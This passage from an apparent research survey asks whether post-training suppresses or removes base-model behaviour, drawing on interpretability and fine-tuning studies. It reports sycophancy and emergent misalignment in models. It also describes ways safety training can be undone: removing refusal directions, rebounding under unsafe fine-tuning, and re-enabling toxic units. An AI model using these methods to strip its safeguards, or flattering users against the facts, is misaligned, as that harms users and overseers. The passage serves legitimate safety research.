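Researchers can avoid learned dictionaries by choosing a concept and comparing its direction in each model. Du and colleagues did this for truthfulness. They gave each model simple true and false statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activation on the false statements from the average on the true ones.

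The resulting directions were very similar in the base, SFT and final versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe built from the base model's direction classified statements in the final model with 81% to 99% accuracy on six sets of statements. Its accuracy was always within four percentage points of that of a probe built from the final model, and was higher on three of the six sets. Adding the base model's direction to the final model's activations also flipped that model's answers between "true" and "false" about as reliably as adding the final model's own direction. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

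For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. Du and colleagues then tested each version's direction on the final Llama model by removing it during harmful requests and adding it during harmless ones. The figures are the percentages of answers containing a standard refusal phrase.

| Refusal direction taken from | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
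|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 98% | 0% |
| Final model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction barely works in the final model, while the SFT model's direction mostly does. The base direction works better in the SFT model, where adding it caused the model to refuse 85% of harmless requests. The base model itself already refused 21% of harmful requests. Transfer from a chat model to its base model works better. Kissane and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction can make its base model refuse, so the base model's later layers can already turn that signal into a refusal.

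These results suggest that post-training built a new internal signal for refusing and connected it to an existing ability to write refusals. The evidence about the refusal direction does not show whether the base model's readiness to continue a harmful text survives post-training.

### The Assistant and other characters

Persona research applies the same method to whole characters, where the survival of old directions is more relevant to reversion. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role and looked for the main ways these averages varied. In all three models, the averages varied most between fantastical or theatrical characters at one end and characters like reviewers and consultants at the other, with the ordinary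 Assistant almost at the reviewer and consultant end. The *Assistant Axis* is the Assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles.

In Gemma, the main dimensions were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions. For this comparison, Lu and colleagues gave the base model answers that the post-trained model had written, rather than having it write its own. The result therefore shows that the base model tells these characters apart in the same way when it reads their answers, but not how readily it would play them.

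A second test addresses that better. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two post-trained models and added it to the activations of their base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as the base models completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters from pretraining, and that associations such as being an AI came later.

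Post-training also seems to hold models to this character only loosely. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis while they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when a user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. When Lu and colleagues artificially pushed the models away from the Assistant, Qwen often claimed a human birthplace or years of work experience, and Llama and Gemma began writing mystical prose.

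This is good evidence that post-training suppresses other characters rather than deleting them, but weaker evidence about the pretrained distribution as a whole. A model that takes on the identity of an economist from São Paulo has left the Assistant's character, but it still answers questions in turn, which a base model often fails to do.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed such directions back to the start of training. A *persona vector* is the difference between a model's average activation when it expresses a trait and when it expresses the opposite. They calculated vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Base models do not follow instructions to play a role, so the prompts described a character named Alex and asked what he would do in a given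 situation.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, so the directions kept changing for a long time. Even so, adding these early vectors to the finished assistant made it express the traits more strongly.

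Post-training weakened this effect without eliminating it. SFT reduced it only for impoliteness, while DPO reduced it for evil and sycophancy as well. Reinforcement learning then made little difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates each persona and "post-training only tunes its volume".

That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. The researchers supplied the direction from outside, so they showed that the assistant's later layers still turn it into cruel or flattering text, but not that the assistant ever produces it on its own. The result also varied between models. In Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model, the general pattern held, but most vectors for evil taken before the last part of pretraining had almost no effect on the assistant.

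### What a shared dictionary can hide

A base model and its post-trained version could share many features whether post-training suppressed a behavior or removed it. Suppose a base model has one feature for questions, one for forum threads and one for helpful replies. A question activates the forum feature, and the model writes more posts. Post-training might keep all three features but make questions activate the helpful-reply feature instead. The behavior was suppressed if a slightly unusual prompt still activates the forum feature and brings the posts back, and removed if the old link from questions to forum posts is gone and the model would have to relearn it. An SAE could find the same dictionary of features in both cases.

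A new feature can also be too small for the usual tools to find. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied ten models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow quirk, such as a false belief, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. They trained a crosscoder so that one group of its features had to predict the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and they included texts written by each model to bring out the differences. They found features for the trained-in behavior in all ten models, and the behavior was usually concentrated in one or two features. Ordinary crosscoders didn't find features that controlled the quirks as strongly. Post-training an assistant is much broader than these cases, so its effects should generally be easier to see, but it might include many narrow changes of this kind.

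Crosscoders miss features exclusive to one model because they are biased toward shared ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, so the crosscoder learns it over a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, the crosscoder found more chat-only features, but more of these were false. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the exclusive features crosscoders do learn often combine several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret.

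In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) measured the bias on artificial data, where they knew which concepts belonged to only one model. Every type of crosscoder learned these concepts later than the shared ones. A version that reserved part of its dictionary for each model recovered more of them, but usually produced more false alarms too. The corrected counts for Gemma and Llama may therefore be too low, both for concepts the chat model gained and for those it lost. Finding only five base-only features in Gemma is a reason to doubt that post-training removed much, but five is not a reliable count of what it removed.

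Minder and colleagues' crosscoders also missed some of the difference between the base and chat models. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the change in behavior than the part they reconstructed. The reconstructed part accounted for much more of the change over the first few words of an answer.

Feature studies are most informative when they concern a specific behavior. To study document continuation, a researcher would need to find the features that lead the base model to continue a document, then check whether they still activate in the chat model on the same prompts and still affect what it writes. Published comparisons have done something close to this for refusal and a handful of character traits. For a base model's ordinary habits, such as writing the next forum post or the rest of a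 script, they show that most of the model's features remain but provide much less evidence about whether the habits remain.

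## Experiments that swap or disable parts of base and post-trained models

Comparing features shows only how similar two models are, because both can have a feature that only one of them uses. To find out what a part of a model does, researchers change only that part and check whether the behavior changes. This is unusually easy with a base model and its post-trained version. They share an architecture, and post-training started from the base model's weights, so parts of one usually still work inside the other.

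No single explanation fits all the behaviors that researchers have tested this way.

### Stitching and patching

*Model stitching* runs a prompt through the lower layers of one model and passes their output to the upper layers of the other. If a behavior that post-training introduced disappears when the lower layers come from the base model, the behavior depended on post-training's changes to those layers.

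*Activation patching* is more selective. A token's activations at a given layer, also called its internal state, can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, and the answer comes from the state at the last token. In activation patching, a researcher runs one model (the donor), saves its states at a chosen layer and chosen tokens, and copies them into the other model (the recipient) while it processes the same prompt. The recipient's own weights do the rest. The share of the difference that the patch transfers is

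share = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient),

where each term is a score on the behavior. A share of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a share of 1 means that the recipient now scores like the donor. Patching every token at one layer amounts to stitching the models together there.

Both methods test causes, but they have limits. A copied state contains everything the lower layers put into it, so a patch shows where the difference between two models is at that depth, but not which computation produced it. Hybrids can also score above or below both of the models they were built from.

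### Telling AI text from human text

Laubrock used both methods to separate changes in what a model represents from changes in its readout. The study compared six open base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. In the main task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. All the evidence is in the text, so the models don't need to recall facts. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries.

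The study measured *sensitivity*, written d′, which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

AUC is the probability that a model gives a random AI text a higher "AI" score than a random human text, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and 0.76 gives about 1. A negative d′ means the model usually scores human texts higher than AI texts. A general bias toward answering "human" doesn't change d′, because it shifts every score equally.

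Linear probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well, so the information was mostly ordinary word choice and style. The models made little use of it in their own answers, for which many d′ values were near zero and some were clearly negative.

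Post-training made the answers worse on average, with a mean change in d′ of −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). On identical plain prompts, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was for Gemma 3 12B on textbook summaries, from 1.64 to 0.68. These figures measure how strongly the models leaned toward each answer, because many of them gave the same final answer to nearly every text. Putting 16 labeled examples in the prompt helped most models, but the post-trained models still trailed their base models in all five comparisons. The examples therefore did not restore the lost sensitivity, as they might have if post-training had only suppressed it.

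Laubrock examined where the change occurs in two models with public checkpoints, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. On the textbook summaries, it happened during SFT, and stitching together layers from the base and SFT models traced it to early layers. SFT lowered Apertus's score from 0.43 to −0.04. Replacing the first 8 of the SFT model's 32 layers with the base model's raised its score to 0.59. The reverse swap, which put the SFT model's first 8 layers into the base model, lowered the base model's score to −0.50. Both hybrids scored outside the range between the base and SFT models, so the exact sizes of these effects are unreliable, but the lower layers determined whether the score rose or fell. In OLMo 2, the change built up over roughly the first 14 layers.

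In the patching experiments, swapping the text's own states between the base and SFT models at layer 16 had almost no effect. Swapping the states after the text, at the question and the answer cue, moved the Apertus SFT model from −0.04 to 0.41 and the base model from 0.43 to −0.42. At lower layers, the text's own states carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. This suggests that by the middle of the network, post-training had mainly changed what information passed from the text to the later tokens. That fits a changed readout, although the change began well before the model's final step.

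### Repairing answers about negation

Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. But the base version of OLMo 2 had a d′ of only 0.80, and the base version of Apertus ranked the statements backward. In both, a probe trained on statements without "not" also got the negated ones backward. The models' general signal for truth seems to have tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation.

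SFT fixed the answers in both models, and the two Gemma 3 models improved in the same way. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly.

| Model (layers) | d′ before and after | Largest share carried by the statement's states | Share carried by the states after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (32) | 0.80 → 3.36 | 82% at layer 12 | 97% at layer 16 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (32) | −0.88 → 4.54 | 23% at layer 14 | 96% at layer 10 |
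| Gemma 3 4B (34) | 0.06 → 3.46 | 19% at layer 11 | 97% at layer 20 |
| Gemma 3 12B (48) | 1.97 → 4.54 | 45% at layer 12 | 100% from layer 20 |

The shares apply to copying post-trained states into the base model. The Gemma results are less certain because the Gemma base models assign only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability to the words "True" and "False".

In OLMo 2, SFT changed how the model encoded negation as well as how it read it out. On the 100 pairs of statements that Laubrock used for patching, the base model had a d′ of 0.34 and the SFT model 3.09. Copying only the SFT model's states for the statement into the base model raised its d′ to 2.59, closing 82% of the gap. The base model's upper layers could therefore already use negation that was properly encoded. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the SFT model encoded negation differently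 even before the question appeared. In Apertus, most of the repair appeared in the states after the statement, as expected from a changed readout.

Differences in training examples may explain why post-training helps models judge truth but hurts their ability to judge authorship. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false in OLMo 2's SFT data, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles, using correct labels in one version and random labels in another.

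| Test texts | d′ after random labels | d′ after correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen articles like the training ones | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on formal writing but worsened them on chats, where the cues that mark news as AI-written indicate the opposite. The probes' accuracy barely changed. Laubrock also fitted a probe for news authorship to the *base* model and applied it to the chats. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for those trained on random labels. A small amount of training had connected the models' answers to a signal the base model already had, even where that signal was misleading.

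The experiment doesn't explain the original decline. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone left the model's judgments close to the base model's, whereas the official SFT had lowered d′ on newspaper passages and textbook summaries to about −0.5.

### Changing only the output layer

At its last step, a language model multiplies its final internal state by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of post-training a change to this step alone could reproduce. They froze the rest of the Llama 2 base model and trained an addition to the matrix, ΔW:

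scores = (W + ΔW) · f(x),

where f(x) is the base model's final state after text x. Training pushed the resulting probabilities toward those of the Llama 2 chat model. The new layer could change which token the model chose, but not how the earlier layers combined information.

| Model | Correct math answers | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
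| 7B base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B base, new output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 13B base, new output layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new layer reproduced all of the chat models' improvement in safety and, on a separate test, in toxicity. Across the two sizes, it recovered 58% of the gain in math and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. Much of the change was in style, such as starting a solution with "To find" and working in steps. On one problem, the altered model set out the right steps but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, where the chat model got 694. The altered model's predictions nearly matched the chat model's for about the first ten tokens of an answer, then diverged more.

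The altered models refused harmful requests while still answering math questions, so the base model's final state must already separate the two well enough to control a refusal. This shows that changing the output layer can produce refusals, but post-training may produce them in another way. The output layer also has many weights, about 131 million in Llama 2 7B. The training questions came from the same four datasets as the test questions.

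### Bypassing toxic components

An early study of preference training found something much closer to a gate. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked with GPT-2 medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each layer of GPT-2 contains a block of 4,096 units, whose combined output is

Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

The vector kᵢ determines how strongly the state x activates unit *i*, and vᵢ is what the unit adds to the state. The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Lee and colleagues found units whose vᵢ made insults and obscenities more likely.

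Lee and colleagues then applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic units hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between their old and new weights. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted x away from the region where those units activate. They suspect that training made many small changes because DPO, like reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, discourages large departures from the starting model.

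To undo the training, Lee and colleagues multiplied kᵢ by 10 in just seven toxic units. Toxicity rose to 0.458, and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. The edit only made existing units easier to activate, so the toxic words must have come from what the model already had. This is strong evidence of suppression, but it lacks a control. They do not report what the same edit does to the original GPT-2, and it might make any version of the model more toxic. Their training also targeted a single trait and never turned GPT-2 into an assistant.

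### Strengthening an old habit

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, seems to work differently. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied science questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly until the prompt included a wrong opinion. They copied the outputs of *attention heads*, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, from the run without the opinion into the run with it. Doing this for just four heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. These "opinion heads" move the opinion to the last token a few layers before other heads retrieve the answer.

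Most of the opinion heads already existed in the base model, and the base and instruct models shared seven of their ten strongest. The instruct model's ten strongest had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 after post-training. This comparison exaggerates the increase because it selects the heads that were strongest after post-training. Across all early heads, the fitted increase was about a third. The heads that retrieve answers barely changed (0.117 before post-training and 0.118 after).

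Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied several kinds of misleading hint in multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion or a fake earlier answer. They found that a few attention heads accounted for most of the hints' effect in three of five models. They then took the base model's weights that control what these heads attend to and what they pass on, and copied them into the post-trained model. That model still followed hints about as often as before, so the difference between the models must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the information that reaches the heads.

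In plain text, most base models often gave in to misleading hints, and post-training reduced this tendency in four of six models. Post-training can appear to cause the tendency in tests that use a chat template, because base models often can't answer questions correctly in that format, which leaves few correct answers for a hint to change. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading hint, Llama 3.1 8B gave in within the chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

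Reinforcement learning then increased the effect of hints between the DPO and final checkpoints in 12 of 13 tests on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. In the smallest model of each family, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between these two checkpoints. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the swap moved the hint's effect in each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to its level in the other. Swapping random sets of layers without the relevant heads moved it less than 30% of the way.

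One study finds stronger opinion heads after post-training, and the other finds that many post-trained models give in less. These findings can both be true because Chen, Ying and colleagues measured the share of an opinion's effect that passes through each head, and that share can grow even when the total effect shrinks.

### A mechanism that the base model lacks

The best evidence that post-training can build something new comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which describes adding a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal state and asking the model whether it detects an "injected thought". The base version of Gemma 3 27B said yes about 40% of the time with an injection and 42% without one, so its answers didn't indicate whether a concept had been injected. The instruct version never said yes without an injection, and said yes to 10.8% of weak injections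 and about 39% of stronger ones.

In OLMo 3.1 32B, this ability first appeared during DPO. The experimenters repeated that stage under different conditions and measured how much more often the model said yes with an injection than without. The difference was 14.4 percentage points after standard DPO, close to zero after DPO with shuffled preferences, and 8.4 points after DPO applied directly to the base model. After SFT on the preferred answers alone, the model said yes less often with an injection than without. The comparison between better and worse answers therefore seems to matter more than the text of the better answers.

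Certain features in Gemma's later layers, which the paper calls gates, push the model toward answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. An injected vector activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which reduce the gates' activity. When the experimenters reset the gates to their usual levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the base model, injection reduced the strongest gate's activity much less. The experimenters chose the gates for their effect in the instruct model, so they could have missed a different mechanism in the base model, but the base model's answers showed no sign of one.

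Removing the direction that controls refusals from the instruct model raised detection of weak injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. If post-training had only suppressed the base model's behavior, false alarms should have risen to around 42%. Refusal training was apparently suppressing an ability that post-training itself had created. Disabling a mechanism that suppresses a behavior can therefore reveal a behavior that did not come from the base model.

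### Gates, readouts and new mechanisms

Of these behaviors, only GPT-2's toxicity closely fits the idea that post-training gates a pretrained behavior. The decline in judging authorship fits a changed readout, at least from the middle of the network onward. Most of the improvement in how Apertus handles negation also fits a changed readout, whereas OLMo 2 additionally learned to encode negated statements differently. Introspective detection fits the idea that post-training creates a new mechanism.

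Refusal probably combines parts already in the base model with parts that post-training adds. The output-layer test shows that the base model has the information needed to decide when to refuse, but the refusal directions that Du and colleagues compared suggest that real post-training builds a new signal from that information.

Sycophancy doesn't fit any of the three explanations well. Pretraining supplies the circuit, and post-training changes how strongly it acts and in which format. The base model's behavior is neither hidden nor gone, and a post-trained model that agrees with a wrong hint may be showing a pretrained behavior that post-training strengthened.

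## How fast old behavior returns under further training

Swapping parts between models shows what those parts do now, while retraining measures how close a post-trained model still is to behaving like its base model. If a behavior disappears during post-training and a little more training brings it back, that suggests the model had stored it all along.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) concludes that a memorized secret "was not removed" from a model edited to stop completing it, because a single training step on the secret brought it back. This assumes that a model without the secret would take longer to learn it. The step counts cover four kinds of edit, which took one to three steps to reverse, and the unedited model, which took two steps to reach the same level of confidence. They don't include a model that never saw the secret, and any language model may be able to learn one short string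 in a step or two. When the experimenters trained the edited model on background text that never mentioned the secret, its probability of completing the secret stayed below 0.3% for 50 steps. A probe could still detect the secret perfectly, so the model may well have stored it, but the speed of relearning doesn't establish that.

A fair test has to rule out the possibility that the behavior is simply easy to learn. One way to express the comparison is a *savings ratio*:

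savings ratio = N_control / N_model.

N_model is the amount of training that brings the lost behavior back to a set level. N_control is the amount that a comparable model that never had the behavior needs to reach the same level on the same data. If the ratio N_control / N_model is 1, the earlier learning did not reduce the training needed. If it is 20, the behavior came back with a twentieth of the training that the control needed.

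To be comparable, a control should have the same general skills as the model being tested and lack only the behavior in question. Marosi and Antal trained chess models without positions in check. These models would have a savings ratio of over 100 against a control with no chess training (not counting the chess models' warm-up phase), even though they had never practiced those positions.

### Elasticity

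The best-known theory of why old behavior returns quickly is *elasticity*. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues call a model elastic if a simple operation can bring it back close to its earlier behavior using far less data than its alignment training did. They derive this property by treating language models as data compressors.

A model that gives the next token a probability of p can encode that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text well is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text well.

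Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree. Every token is a 0 or a 1, every response is a path down from the root, and the weight of a branch is the share of responses that pass through it. A model of limited size can capture the tree only down to a certain depth, which they assume increases with the model's size. A model that trains on several datasets learns the combined tree, in which the probability of branch *j* is

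p(j) = Σ |Dᵢ| pᵢ(j) / Σ |Dᵢ|.

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset *i*, and pᵢ(j) is the branch's probability within that dataset. The largest dataset therefore has the most influence on the combined tree.

Now take a large pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, and a new dataset D₃ that is smaller still. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|. The main theorem describes what happens to the compression of the first two datasets as the third one grows:

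dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl).

The quantities γ₁ and γ₂ are normalized measures of how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and Θ means that the two sides are proportional up to a bounded factor. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the new data affects compression of the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as much as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiffer spring stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness.

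"Language Models Resist Alignment" predicts two effects, *resistance* and *rebound*. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound is its return toward that distribution when later training goes against the alignment training. Rebound should be faster in models that have had more alignment training.

The theorem depends on the strong assumptions that the datasets are independent of one another and that their branch probabilities all follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few branches have much of the probability. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation. A more serious problem for relearning is that the theorem ignores the order of training. It treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, whereas a real model trains on D₃ last, after training on the other two has stopped. Taken literally,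 the combined tree would also give a small alignment dataset almost no influence in the first place, yet fairly small amounts of SFT can turn a base model into an assistant.

The printed theorem also doesn't match its interpretation. The normalized measure is log M − γ, where γ is the compressed length divided by the original length and M is the number of leaves in the tree, so a higher value should mean better compression. Under the theorem, both values rise as D₃ grows, but the paper interprets this as compression getting worse. At most, the theorem describes how strongly new data affects each dataset, so the evidence for rebound has to come from the experiments.

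To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each one after each third of the training data. They then trained later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones. Training on the earlier checkpoints' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large (0.227 against 0.323 for Llama 3 8B on general instructions) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama 2 7B on questions about common misconceptions). However, every checkpoint came from supervised fine-tuning, so no model returned to its base state. The two directions also used different target texts, and if the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers, any model would fit them more easily.

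In their rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe conversations. The more positive or safe examples a model was trained on, the higher its score started, the faster it dropped after a few negative or unsafe examples, and the lower it ended. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. In further tests, the initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

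These results show that a small amount of training can quickly reverse the effect of a larger amount, but they don't show whether the returning behavior survived the earlier training or was learned again. The negative examples teach negative text directly, and the experiment has no control that lacked the behavior, so it can't provide a savings ratio. Larger models and models with more pretraining also tend to learn new tasks from fewer examples, so a steeper drop might only mean that they learned the negative data faster. The pattern also appeared when Ji and colleagues reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, so it isn't specific to alignment.

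### Rebound without a stored original

A later theory explains rebound without assuming a pull toward pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how one step of SFT changes the probability *s* that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, where each answer is a single token and training on one token doesn't carry over to others, the change is proportional to

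s(1 − s) · [−s·C₊ + (1 − s)·C₋ + F].

C₊, the sum of the squared probabilities of the model's aligned answers, measures how concentrated those answers are. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same aligned answer. C₋ is the same measure for the other answers, and F is the pull of the new training data. The first two terms in the brackets are the rebound.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests (*s* = 0.9) and C₋ is 0.1. If it always refuses with the same sentence, C₊ is 1 and the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it uses ten refusals equally often, C₊ is 0.1 and the rebound is only −0.08. When *s* is low, the rebound can become positive and push toward alignment. Neither term includes the pretraining data, so a model could rebound even if it had not stored its old distribution.

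Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, which they first trained briefly on ordinary instructions. Models trained to be safe quickly returned to their starting safety rate when further trained on unsafe data, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained on harmful advice recovered just as quickly when further trained on good advice. Models with narrow safety training, which had learned a single fixed refusal, lost their safety faster than models that had learned varied refusals, even when the later data consisted of ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues describe these results only as consistent with their theory, because they could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size.

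They also checked whether a model whose behavior has returned to its starting level matches the original in other respects. They trained a model in one direction, then in the other until its score was within half a percentage point of the original (three points for the misalignment test). In Gemma 2 2B, the average log-probability per token of the safe training answers was −1.38 before any of this training. After the reversal, it was −1.15 in a model that had received 128 steps of safety training and −1.04 in one that had received 1,024.

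Some of the rise from −1.38 could come from the second stage, which used similarly formatted answers to the same prompts. But the difference between 128 and 1,024 steps suggests that a trace of the safety training remained. Models with more of the original training also relearned it faster. So a post-trained model can return to its old score on a test without returning to its old distribution, and it may be easier to realign than a model that was never aligned.

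Harmless fine-tuning is a better test than harmful fine-tuning, because harmless data doesn't teach the behavior that returns. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), Poppi and Lukas propose that a large early phase of training leaves a dominant pattern in the model, and that later alignment moves the model only a short distance from it. They define a *reversion direction* in the model's activations, pointing back toward a reference for that earlier phase, and measure whether fine-tuning moves the activations along it.

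The movement had a cosine similarity of 0.43 with the reversion direction after one update and 0.65 by step 20. All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions. This comparison is weak evidence, because a model's activations tend to vary along a fairly small number of directions, and any of these might align with the movement better than a random one. Poppi and Lukas got more convincing evidence by blocking movement along the reversion direction. This lowered the cosine at step 100 from 0.65 to −0.21 and the share of harmful answers from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little effect on the task the model was learning.

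This is good evidence that the direction contributes to the early loss of safety. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that it is the only direction involved in safety or that they observed the dominant pattern itself. Fine-tuning could also be either restoring something from the base model or weakening the refusals that post-training added, which would raise the rate of harmful answers even if nothing from the base model returned.

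The same uncertainty applies to *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that this is better understood as an erosion of earlier alignment, and reports that training on insecure code changes the model's internals in ways that oppose alignment. Erosion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues produced broad misalignment in base models that had received only brief instruction training and so had little alignment to erode.

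In August 2025, the researcher Jack Morris released a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that writes free-running text much like a base model. According to VentureBeat (2025), he said he had recovered the original distribution "with some error", but not the original weights. OpenAI has released only the post-trained model, so outsiders can't measure the error by comparing the converted model with the original base model. The converted model still sometimes acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt looks like a conversation. Morris's work shows that a post-trained model can easily be made to write like a base model, but not that its probabilities match the original base model's.

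### Models with a known history

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building models whose abilities they already know. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by compiling small programs directly into a model's weights and by training other models on strings generated by an artificial grammar.

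In the main task, Jain and colleagues first trained a model to count certain letters in a string, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting *a* and adding one. They call an added step like this a *wrapper* because it changes the output of an old ability without changing the ability itself.

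Models with little earlier practice at counting *b* often learned the wrapper. They seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored it when the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate. A linear probe could usually still recover the number of *a*'s from the model's activations. In the compiled models, attention stayed on the old letter after gentle fine-tuning. It changed only when fine-tuning used both a higher learning rate and data that didn't allow the shortcut.

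Jain and colleagues then retrained the models to count *a*. The control, which had learned to count *b* in pretraining, needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher learning rate. Models with plenty of earlier practice on both letters recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps, a savings ratio of 4.5 to 45. Models that had learned a wrapper took about 3,000 steps, a ratio of 1.5, even though removing a few neurons could restore the old ability in this kind of model. A behavior can therefore be largely intact and still return slowly, because training doesn't necessarily find the smallest change that would restore it.

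The researchers also trained small language models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The control had never been trained on stories with twists. Some of the fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 44% or 69% of their stories before retraining, so the fairest comparison is between the control and the two models that had dropped to its starting rate. The table shows the share of each model's stories that had a twist as it trained on stories with twists.

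| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
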